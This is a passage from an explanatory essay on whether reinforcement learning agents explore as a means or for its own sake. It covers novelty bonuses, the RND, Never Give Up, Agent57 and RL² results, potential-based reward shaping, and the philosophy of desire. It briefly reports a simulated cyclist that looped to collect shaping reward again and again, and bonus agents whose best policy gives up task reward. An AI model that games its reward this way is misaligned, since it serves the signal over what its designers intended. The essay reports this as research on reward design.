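# Learned exploration and built-in curiosity: whether an artificial agent explores as a means or for its own sake

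## Reward, desire and the difference between means and ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring the most reward, a numerical signal. Nobody tells the agent what to do, so it has to explore. Engineers can encourage exploration directly with a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for reaching states that are new, rare or hard to predict. They can also reward the agent only for doing the tasks they set (the task reward) and train it on so many different tasks that it learns to explore first, because what it finds out helps it later. Whether either kind of agent wants to explore, and whether it could want to for the sake of exploring, is as much a question for the philosophy of desire as for engineering.

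Two hypothetical agents are in identical furnished rooms, each with a hidden key. The novelty agent gets a small bonus whenever it sees a part of the room it has not seen before. The key agent gets a reward only when it picks up the key, but it trained in thousands of other rooms, with the key in a different place each time. For the first few minutes, an onlooker could not tell the agents apart, because both open drawers, look behind the curtains and lift the rug. Does either agent want to explore, and if both do, do they want it in the same way?

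### How a reinforcement learner works

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action available in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually discounted for delay, so that each further step multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If picking up the key earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, an agent that picks it up on its next step has a return of 1, and an agent that needs three steps has a return of 0.81. The value of a state is the agent's average return if it starts there and follows its policy.

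Reward and value often differ. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

Agents have to estimate values from experience, and a central method for this is temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give its simplest form in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook:

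V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Here V(Sₜ) is the current estimate for the state the agent is leaving, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward on this step, V(Sₜ₊₁) is the estimate for the state it arrives in, and α sets how fast the estimates change. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things look one step later. Suppose the estimate for the desk is 0.2. The agent opens the desk drawer, gets no reward, and sees the key, a state with an estimate of 0.8. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the estimate for the desk rises to 0.46.

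Sutton and Barto illustrate temporal-difference learning with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes, reaches the car five minutes later to find it raining, revises the total to 40, and gets home after 43. A learner that waits for the outcome can correct its first guess only after arriving home, whereas a temporal-difference learner starts moving that guess toward 40 on reaching the car. In this way value spreads backwards from rewards to the states that come before them. The office acquires a value even though the agent was never rewarded for being there, and much of the later argument about learned exploration depends on what that acquired value is.

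In a room with a single key, if every estimate starts at zero, the method teaches the agent nothing until it happens to find the key, because the error is zero at every step before then. Even an agent that has found some reward must choose between repeating what has worked and trying actions that have not yet brought reward but might work better. Where chance affects the outcome, it has to try those actions many times. A crude remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then. A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it finds the key, and designers commonly combine the bonus and the task reward in a weighted sum, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

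The key agent needs no bonus because it learns at two speeds. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. The outer loop is slow training across many kitchens, which makes the robot good at learning its way around a new one. The inner loop is finding the pots in one new kitchen and remembering where they were. Researchers call this arrangement meta-reinforcement learning. In the version most relevant here, the outer loop sets the weights (the connection strengths) of a neural network with a memory, and then stops. The inner loop runs in the network's changing activity, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it can go on learning while the weights stay frozen. A trial is one attempt at a task, and an episode is a run of trials at the same task, across which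 the agent keeps its memory; Beck and colleagues use the two words the other way round. An outer loop can also set a reward function instead of weights. Evolution seems to have done something similar, since organisms receive no reward function from nature and, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, must have evolved preferences of some sort.

### What it is to want something

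A desire is final if a person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it because it leads to something else they want. The same desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. His desire counts as final because he wants his child to do well at least partly for its own sake. When philosophers call a desire instrumental, they normally mean that it is merely instrumental and would disappear without the desire for the further end.

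Some desires look instrumental but are desires for an instance of what a person already wants, rather than a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these realizer desires. For example, a person who wants to be tolerant may decide not to yell at a drunk outside the window. Keeping quiet is itself an act of tolerance. Similarly, if the novelty agent wants novelty for its own sake, opening a particular drawer is an instance of what it wants, and its indifference to the same drawer an hour later does not show that the drawer was only a means.

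Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts naturalistic theories of desire by the feature they treat as essential: that desires lead to action, that they are connected to pleasure, or that they let us learn from reward. The action theory is the most widely held. In its simplest form, it implies that both agents desire to explore, since both are disposed to open drawers. This form seems too permissive. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, introduces the problem with Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He does not seem to want the radios on. A stricter action theory requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about the desired thing, so the agents can desire to explore only if they have beliefs. A pleasure theory rules out desire in both agents unless they have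 feelings.

The reward theory is easier to apply to a machine. Timothy Schroeder set it out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Arpaly and Schroeder made it the basis of a moral psychology in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, to want something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. A reward, in this technical sense, is whatever triggers the kind of learning that makes the behaviour that led to it more likely in future. In an example of theirs that Pober quotes, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If the smile sets off a learning signal in Juan's brain that strengthens the step, then the smile is a reward, and Juan wants it, or more likely wants the approval behind it. His desire is the standing arrangement by which each representation of his partner's approval helps to produce such a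 signal, rather than the signal itself, which lasts only a moment. Pober compares this to a light bulb on a switch.

Schroeder's case for the theory starts from the brain. Desires move people to act, please them when fulfilled and draw their attention. He argues that one structure, the system that releases dopamine, underlies all these effects, and that its output is reward-based learning. He concludes that desire is the state of this system that produces the effects, by the same reasoning that led chemists to identify water with H₂O.

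There is good evidence that the system learns roughly as the equation above describes. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials the dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the cells fired at the light instead of the juice, which was no longer unexpected. The inference from this to a theory of desire is less secure. People with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is failing, lose the motivation to act, and Arpaly and Schroeder cite this as support for their theory. But a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that desires might need dopamine to produce action without all being located in the dopamine system. According to the same journal's review of *Three Faces of Desire*, the dopamine signal carries novelty and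 uncertainty as well as reward, and about 14 percent of the cells fire at unpleasant things such as pain.

On Schroeder's theory, the novelty agent wants novelty for its own sake, because new sights drive its learning. This assumes that the agent can represent a sight as new, since on his theory an agent can only desire what it can represent. Only the key drives the key agent's learning, so looking in drawers brings no reward and, like grinding beans, has value only as a means. Schroeder's theory covers only final desires, so it leaves open whether the key agent wants to explore at all. On Haas's broader theory, an organism desires whatever it unconsciously assigns a reward or an expected value, so the key agent could want to explore as a means.

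The task reward drove learning in the outer loop, which has stopped. If the trained network contains its own reward system, running in the inner loop, then what that system treats as a reward depends on the network, and the designers' choice of task reward does not guarantee what that will be.

The main objection to the reward theory is that it drops nearly everything people ordinarily mean by wanting. On this theory, a creature could desire sunny days without doing anything to bring them about or feeling any better when the sun came out. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), illustrated the objection with two imaginary species in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*. The Unconditionable pursue goals and feel frustration when they fail and delight when they succeed, as people do, but they are born with all the abilities they need and no reward signal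 ever changes their dispositions. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, which strengthen whatever tic happens to come before certain outcomes, but they never do anything out of a belief that it will bring about such an outcome. Sinhababu finds it clear that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit have none, whereas the reward theory implies the reverse.

Arpaly and Schroeder reply that desires are a natural kind, states of the brain that commonly cause impulses to act but need not. Someone who knows no chemistry might insist that any clear, drinkable liquid is water, and would be wrong. On this view, the familiar effects of desire help us identify what the word refers to, and science then has to discover what that is.

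This answer is reasonable for people and other mammals, if the neuroscience holds up. It works less well for artificial agents, because a kind that scientists identify in mammalian brains might not include a program that shares only the learning rule. Some artificial agents also resemble Sinhababu's species. An agent with frozen weights resembles the Unconditionable, unless its inner loop counts as reward learning. A simple learner that strengthens whatever came before a reward, with no model of what leads to what, looks much like a Creature of Habit. The theory's conclusions about the two agents are therefore provisional.

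### Where an appetite comes from and what it does now

"Appetite" here is a loose word for a lasting pull toward something, whichever theory of desire is right. It is easy to confuse where an appetite came from with the role it plays now. A derived appetite is one that the agent acquired because its object helped satisfy an earlier appetite. A basic appetite is one that the agent did not acquire in this way, though it still has causes. Evolution may have put it there, or a designer may have written it into an artificial agent's reward function.

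A desire derived from other desires can still be final, meaning that its object is wanted for its own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder gives the example of a baby that wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence often comes just before both. If the baby notices the connection, it will want her there as a means. Whether or not it notices, the learning that follows each feed and nappy change will tend to give it a further desire for her presence as such.

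| | The person now wants it for its own sake (final) | The person wants it only for what it leads to (instrumental) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: no earlier appetite gave rise to it | A baby's wish for gentle touch | Disputed. Perhaps the wish for food, if people want food only to keep the body in balance |
| Derived: it arose by serving an earlier appetite | A child's wish for its mother's company, which grew out of feeding and dry nappies | Wanting to smell the cat litter to find out how urgently it needs cleaning |

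The cat litter example is also Schroeder's. It is a small case of exploration as a means, because the owner cares about the smell only for what it reveals.

Three of the cells fill easily. The likeliest candidate for the top right also comes from Schroeder, who treats the desire for food as instrumental. It rises and falls with hunger, and he thinks it serves standing, unconscious desires to keep blood sugar, salt and the like at set levels. The reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a stretch. A hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll, and although the body's need for balance explains why children have such an appetite, it does not follow that the child wants balance. A patient who has lost all interest in food and eats only to stay alive seems to have lost the inborn appetite and gained a new, derived wish in its place, so this case does not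 seem to fill the cell either. A desire that exists only for the sake of another normally comes from that other desire, so the cell is probably empty, or nearly so, unless inborn wiring can supply the means and the end together.

Even if basic appetites are nearly always final, a final appetite need not be basic, as the child's appetite for its mother shows. So showing that an agent learned to explore because exploring served something else does not show that it still explores only for that reason.

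Designers add a novelty bonus to help the agent solve problems, so the novelty agent's curiosity is a means to the designers' ends. That doesn't make the agent's own appetite instrumental, just as the usefulness of eating doesn't turn a child's wish for a roll into a wish for survival. The novelty agent's appetite is basic and, on the reward theory, final. The key agent's appetite for looking around, if it has one, is derived, since it exists only because looking around turned up keys. It is disputed whether this appetite is also final.

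The word "intrinsic" has different meanings in philosophy, machine learning and psychology. Philosophers call a desire intrinsic when it is for something for its own sake. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is part of the agent's own learning algorithm, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the agent can compute the reward from its own observations alone. Engineers call the reward for the task extrinsic. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its inherent satisfaction. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) warns against confusing this with where a motivation arises. Hunger arises inside the body, but it is an extrinsic motivation because what the hungry agent is after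 comes from the environment.

The key agent shows that these uses can conflict. Its reward for the key is extrinsic in the engineer's sense. But if the agent's reward system still treats the key as a reward, then on Schroeder's theory the agent desires the key intrinsically. A reader who takes "intrinsic reward" to mean "something the agent wants for its own sake" will judge both agents without examining either. The terms "task reward", "novelty bonus" and "final desire" avoid this problem.

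There are three views of the key agent. On the first, it explores only as a means to later reward and has no further appetite for finding things out. On the second, exploring that began as a means can become an end, much as the mother's company does for the child. On the third, the contrast between means and ends fits neither agent, because wanting something as a means or as an end takes more than a reward signal and a policy shaped by it.

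## Agents that are rewarded for novelty

### How a bonus enters learning

At each step, the novelty agent learns from a single number, which adds two rewards together:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer chooses the weight β. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Never Give Up* that researchers typically train agents on this total but measure their performance by the task reward alone. The learning rule stays the same, with the total in place of Rₜ₊₁ in the temporal-difference equation. The equation does not separate the part of the total that came from the task from the part that came from novelty.

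Suppose the curtain in the furnished room hides an empty alcove. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and β is 0.5, and the bonus for a first look is 1. When the agent draws the curtain, it gets a task reward of 0 and a total reward of 0.5. If it expects nothing further from the alcove, the error is 0.5, and its estimate for the spot in front of the curtain rises from 0 to 0.25. The next time it walks from the door to that spot, ignoring any bonus for the spot itself, the error is 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225, and its estimate for the door rises to about 0.11. The door now has value because it leads to something new, just as the desk had value because it led to the key. So even if a novelty agent wants new sights for their own sake, it walks to the curtain only as a means of getting one.

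### What the bonus pays for

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If n is the number of visits, including the present one, then

bonus = 1/√n

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions that earlier work used both this form and 1/n. With β at 0.5, the weighted bonus is 0.5 on the first visit, 0.25 on the 4th and 0.1 on the 25th. Suppose the room also has a lever that gives a task reward of 0.1 at every pull and is so familiar that its bonus is negligible. An agent that simply compares the two rewards will choose the alcove 24 times, have no preference on the 25th, and choose the lever from then on. It gives up 2.4 in task reward over those 24 visits. In general, the break-even visit is number (β / task reward)², so doubling β would move it to the 100th visit. With a bonus of 1/n and β at 0.5, it would be the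 5th.

An agent that learns by temporal differences acts on its estimates, which lag behind the bonus. In the example above, the estimate for the spot in front of the curtain peaks at about 0.30 after the second look. After the fourth look it is still about 0.27, although the bonus for that look was only 0.25. The agent therefore keeps going back for slightly longer than the bonus alone would justify.

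Counting works only if states recur. In a video game, hardly any screen appears twice in exactly the same form, so designers often use prediction error instead. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a neural network tries to predict the result of each action, and the bonus measures how wrong it was:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent observes, aₜ is its action, φ condenses an observation into a list of numbers, and f is the network's prediction of the next list. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The bonus falls as a place becomes familiar, but a television showing random static never becomes predictable, so an agent with this bonus may stay in front of it.

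Random network distillation avoids this problem by giving the predictor a question with a fixed answer. A "target" network, whose weights are random and never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce that list, and the bonus is its error:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error in predicting these arbitrary numbers can measure novelty because a network usually makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the training set included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

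A fourth kind of bonus pays for learning progress. If eₜ is the prediction error now and eₜ₊ₖ is the error after k more updates, then

bonus = eₜ − eₜ₊ₖ

The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a bonus for learning progress. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) explains the idea with an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A dark room is boring to a curious agent because the agent immediately learns all there is to know about it and can make no further progress. Measuring progress takes a lot of computation, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

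These formulas reward different things, so "novelty" is a loose name for what such an agent might want. Nagel argues that curious animals have an appetite for surprise, and that this amounts to a desire for knowledge because animals like us learn from what surprises them. The argument applies to an artificial agent only if the agent also learns from whatever earns its bonus. On the reward theory, an agent with a prediction-error bonus wants its predictions to fail, if it can represent such failures, but it may not learn anything from them. A learning-progress bonus comes closest to rewarding knowledge itself.

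### Two experiments from 2018

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player looks for keys, doors and treasure in a level of 24 rooms. Points can be hundreds of actions apart, and for years learning agents made little progress on it. Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on this game and five others with rare rewards. They ran the same learning algorithm with and without the bonus, usually on 128 copies of a game at once and for nearly two billion frames. The table gives average final scores.

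| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus more than tripled the agent's score on Montezuma's Revenge and let it succeed on Venture, where it failed without the bonus, but it didn't help on Pitfall! or Solaris. With a different bonus, which rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next observation, it scored only 400 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below its score with no bonus.

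When Burda and colleagues removed the game's points, an agent with only the bonus still found more than half the rooms. An agent that received both points and the bonus often began to interact with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and moved in between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high. This looks like exploration for its own sake, since the agent had no prospect of more points, but it was still receiving the bonus. The behavior therefore doesn't show how the agent would act once the bonus stopped.

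The bonus also gave the agent too little incentive to pass up immediate rewards for distant novelty. To finish the first level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors, which give a reward as soon as they are opened. The agent therefore stumbled on this strategy only rarely.

The curiosity-only study, which Burda and Edwards also led, used almost no task reward. It covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., mazes and simulated robots. The researchers hid the score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score. The researchers used the score only afterwards, to measure what the agents had learned.

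The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 percent of the Atari games when it used the better of two methods for condensing the screen. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels in a larger training run. When curious agents controlled both sides of a game of Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game program broke down. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

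Burda and colleagues explain the successes partly by game design, since designers draw players onward by putting new things where the points are. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the game brings back the familiar full wall. A curious agent therefore hits bricks and tries to stay alive, although it is never rewarded for points. An onlooker would think it was playing for the score. They would make the opposite mistake about the key agent, which looks curious although its designers rewarded it only for the key. Novelty and task reward go together in the setting where each agent trained, so its behaviour there is a poor guide to its goal.

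They also tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. An agent with only the task reward did not find the goal in any trial, while an agent that also had the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Bonuses are usually added to help agents find task rewards like this one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) reserves "bonus-based" for methods that add to the task reward in this way and calls exploration without any task reward "intrinsically motivated". Most working systems are bonus-based, so their two rewards can conflict.

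### When a bonus changes the best behaviour

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the conflict between task reward and novelty with an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, in which an agent and a coin start at random places. Stepping on the coin earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. An agent maximises its task reward by taking the shortest path to the coin. If the novelty bonus is large enough, however, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit other squares until the episode runs out, which earns no task reward. The conflict would disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, because the agent could then explore afterwards.

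A bonus agent may give up task reward for novelty, in the technical sense that the policy that earns the highest total reward earns less task reward than another policy would. The key agent also passes up immediate rewards when it explores, but if it has learned its task well, it earns more task reward later as a result, which the novelty agent in the coin room does not.

How long the sacrifice lasts depends on the bonus. If the bonus is based on a count kept over the agent's lifetime, as in the example of the alcove and the lever, the sacrifice ends once the place is familiar. In the coin room, the bonus resets every episode, so a policy that maximises the total will avoid the coin every time.

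Some extra rewards can never have this effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, gives each state a fixed number. It works rather like height on a hill. Suppose the door has a potential of 0 and the desk a potential of 0.6, and leave discounting aside by setting γ to 1. Walking from the door to the desk earns 0.6, walking back costs 0.6, and the round trip earns nothing.

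The general proof follows the same idea. Over a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and nothing else. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping can still speed up learning, as a novelty bonus can.

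Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the most. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist that was supposed to reach a goal learned to ride in a loop instead, because each lap earned the extra reward again. If that reward had been a difference in potential, the laps would have earned nothing. An ordinary novelty bonus isn't a difference in potential either, because the agent gains 0.5 for its first look into the alcove and doesn't lose it on leaving.

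Recent work tries to combine the two. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives methods for converting a novelty bonus into a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, roughly, the agent collects its bonuses during the episode and loses them all at the last step. The proof requires that no bonus depend on what the agent does later. In the coin room, an agent that wandered for 200 steps would lose all its bonuses for new squares and have no coin, so the best policy is once again to go for the coin.

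This complicates the link between wanting something for its own sake and being willing to give up something else for it. New squares still drive the converted agent's learning, which on Schroeder's theory counts in favour of saying that it wants them for their own sake. Yet the agent's best policy never gives up any task reward to see one. The deduction at the end also drives learning, and the theory gives no obvious way to weigh it against the earlier rewards.

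Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods, including novelty bonuses, and points out that the classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed, whereas in current systems novelty wears off and value estimates improve as the agent learns. The twelve also include shaping by foundation models (large general-purpose models) and learning rewards from human preferences, a standard way of training language models. Preference learning rewards a language model for answers that people like, whether or not they are new, so it is not a novelty bonus. To give a language model a novelty bonus, a designer would have to add a reward for unusual answers or lines of reasoning to its reward for good ones, and the same conflict could then arise.

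### What remains when training ends

Most systems stop computing the bonus when training ends. With random network distillation, the policy chooses each action from what the agent observes. The program computes the bonus afterwards and uses it only to adjust the weights. After training, an engineer could delete both the target and predictor networks without changing the agent's actions.

If the policy has no memory, the agent lost interest in familiar things during training only because its weights changed. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, it will respond to a closed drawer the same way on the tenth occasion as on the first, provided the drawer looks the same. It will still tend to open drawers, but it cannot tell whether it has opened this one before.

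Badia and colleagues designed Never Give Up because ordinary novelty bonuses fade as an agent becomes familiar with its environment, leaving it no reason to return to places it has not fully explored. The Never Give Up bonus uses a memory that starts empty in each episode. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to similar states in that episode, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5 that is higher for states the agent has rarely visited across all episodes. Given a new maze in every episode and no task reward, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack. On Pitfall!, it explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 rooms before its first reward.

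The agent also receives its latest bonus as an input, alongside the picture on the screen. Badia and colleagues warn that the exploring "cannot be easily turned off" because this bonus never fades. To solve this, they trained one network to follow up to 32 policies, each with its own value of β, from 0 to 0.3. All the scores they report come from the policy with β at 0, which is trained to maximize only task reward. The network still receives the novelty signal when it follows that policy, so it has information about what is new even though the policy isn't rewarded for novelty.

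Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up and the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, goes a step further. It stores two estimates for each action, one of future task reward and one of future bonuses, in separate networks, and acts on their weighted sum:

value = task value + β × novelty value

A follow-up, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), explains that the separation keeps the learning of one estimate from disturbing the other. The separation also lets an engineer see how much of an action's estimated value comes from expected novelty. In both training and evaluation, another part of the program chooses β by checking which policies have brought the most task reward. In the game Hero it generally chose a high β, so the agent was generally still pursuing novelty when Badia and colleagues evaluated it on that game. The program chose novelty-seeking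 policies because they had scored well, but those policies give weight to novelty directly, without working out whether it will lead to points.

If someone then froze Agent57's weights, its estimates of future bonuses would still guide its actions, but the bonuses would no longer teach it anything. They would be cached values, meaning stored estimates of how good an action is that the agent uses without recalculating the action's consequences. On an action theory of desire, this may be enough for the agent to still want novelty. The answer is less clear on the reward theory, which ties desire to learning. A person who took a drug that blocked learning for an hour would presumably keep their desires, since the arrangement that constitutes them would still be in place. The same might be true of a frozen agent whose training could resume at any time. If an engineer deleted the machinery that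 turns novelty into learning, the arrangement would be gone, and on this theory the agent would no longer want novelty for its own sake, even if it kept opening drawers. It would then be in much the same position as the key agent, unless the key agent's memory contains a reward system of its own.

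## Agents that learn to explore from task reward alone

The key agent's designers let it keep its memory from one trial to the next and rewarded it only for finding keys. It learned to explore, even though it had no mechanism for turning novelty into learning. Two teams described this method in 2016, using slot machines and small mazes. Others have since applied it to large three-dimensional worlds and to language models.

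### One reward, many tasks

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, each trained a neural network with a memory on one task after another. At the start of an episode, the program clears the network's memory and draws a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden target. At every step the network receives the latest observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. In *RL²* it attempts the same maze more than once, and after each trial the program returns it to a starting point without clearing its memory. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase

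J = average over tasks of (return in trial 1 + return in trial 2 + … + return in trial K)

where K is the number of trials in an episode.

J counts the rewards from all the trials and includes no bonus for novelty. Suppose the agent spends most of its first trial searching the room and finds the key in the desk. If it remembers this, it can walk straight to the desk in later trials. Because the rewards from those trials also count, training strengthens the search as well as the walk. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore the task as fast as possible. If the agent forgot where the key was, its search would not help in later trials, and if the key were always in the desk, the agent would have no reason to search.

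Wang and colleagues tested the method on bandits, which are sets of slot-machine arms that each pay out with their own unknown probability. They trained a small network on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, froze its weights and gave it 300 new bandits. It lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, which is the optimal strategy in some versions of the problem. These results come from the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they do not show how well the method usually does. When the researchers stopped telling the network what reward it had received, its choices were no better than chance, which shows that the frozen network had been learning about each bandit from its rewards.

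Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls. The table gives average total reward. The greedy strategy always picks the arm with the best average so far and never explores on purpose.

| Bandit | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

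Deliberate exploration hardly matters with only 10 pulls, but it matters a great deal with 500, where RL² falls well short of the Gittins index. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it performed as well as the Gittins strategy itself. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

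Duan and colleagues also compared RL² with a method that adds an exploration bonus for rarely visited states and actions, using small random worlds with ten states. With 10 trials in each world, RL² earned 156.2 and the bonus method 150.2. With 100 trials, the bonus method earned slightly more, 1,935.1 to 1,913.7. They think RL² does better with 10 trials because it stops exploring sooner. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, far too many to estimate in 10 trials, and an agent trained with that many trials per world can learn not to try to estimate them.

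In the maze experiment, the agent had two trials in each maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.04 at every step. Its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first trial and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had learned. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and explored again. Faulty memory explains this renewed exploration as well as a love of exploring would.

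### What information is worth

Decision theorists would call the key agent's situation a Bayes-adaptive problem. The agent does not know which task it is in, so its beliefs about the task form part of its situation, and an action can change those beliefs as well as the world. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to the dual control theory that A. A. Feldbaum published in 1960, in which a controller steers both a system and its own estimate of that system. For a bandit with h pulls left, the value of a set of beliefs b is

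V_h(b) = max over arms a of [R(b, a) + average of V_{h−1}(b′)]

R(b, a) is the expected reward from arm a given the agent's beliefs b. The new beliefs, b′, depend on the reward the arm gives, and the average is over the possible rewards. The value is zero when no pulls are left. Information earns no reward of its own. It adds value only through the last term, and only if it improves later choices.

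Suppose a machine has two arms. The agent knows that one always pays 0.5. It has never tried the other, which always pays 1 (with probability 0.4) or always pays 0 (with probability 0.6). A single pull reveals which. If the agent has H pulls and tries the unknown arm first, then with probability 0.4 it earns 1 on every pull. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first pull and 0.5 on each of the rest. On average it earns

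0.4H + 0.6 × 0.5(H − 1) = 0.7H − 0.3

If it ignores the unknown arm, it earns 0.5H.

| Pulls (H) | Try the unknown arm first | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The first pull of the unknown arm loses 0.1 in expected reward, because it yields 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. In return, every later pull yields 0.7 on average instead of 0.5. Over H pulls, the value of the information is therefore 0.2(H − 1), which is zero for one pull and exceeds the initial loss for two or more. If the pulls went on forever with discount factor γ, trying the unknown arm would increase total expected reward whenever γ was above one third.

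If the agent also receives a novelty bonus of 0.2 for pulling an arm it has never tried, the unknown arm is worth 0.6 on the first pull, and the agent tries it even if there will be no second pull. The two agents also behave differently if the untried arm is certain to pay 0.4. Its average payment is the same as before, but there is nothing to learn. An agent that maximises only task reward never pulls it, however many pulls it has, while the agent with the bonus pulls it once.

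The value of information also depends on how the tasks are built. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits with linked arms, where one arm gave a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Pulling either arm gives the agent the same information, so it never has to give up reward to learn. A bonus for untried arms would still encourage it to try an arm it already had good reason to think was worse.

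These calculations give the best policy for an agent with correct beliefs. A trained network may come close to that policy without calculating any values, because the outer loop strengthens behaviour that led to more reward. High scores on bandits therefore do not show whether the network estimates the value of what it could learn or has acquired habits that work well on bandits.

### The Adaptive Agent

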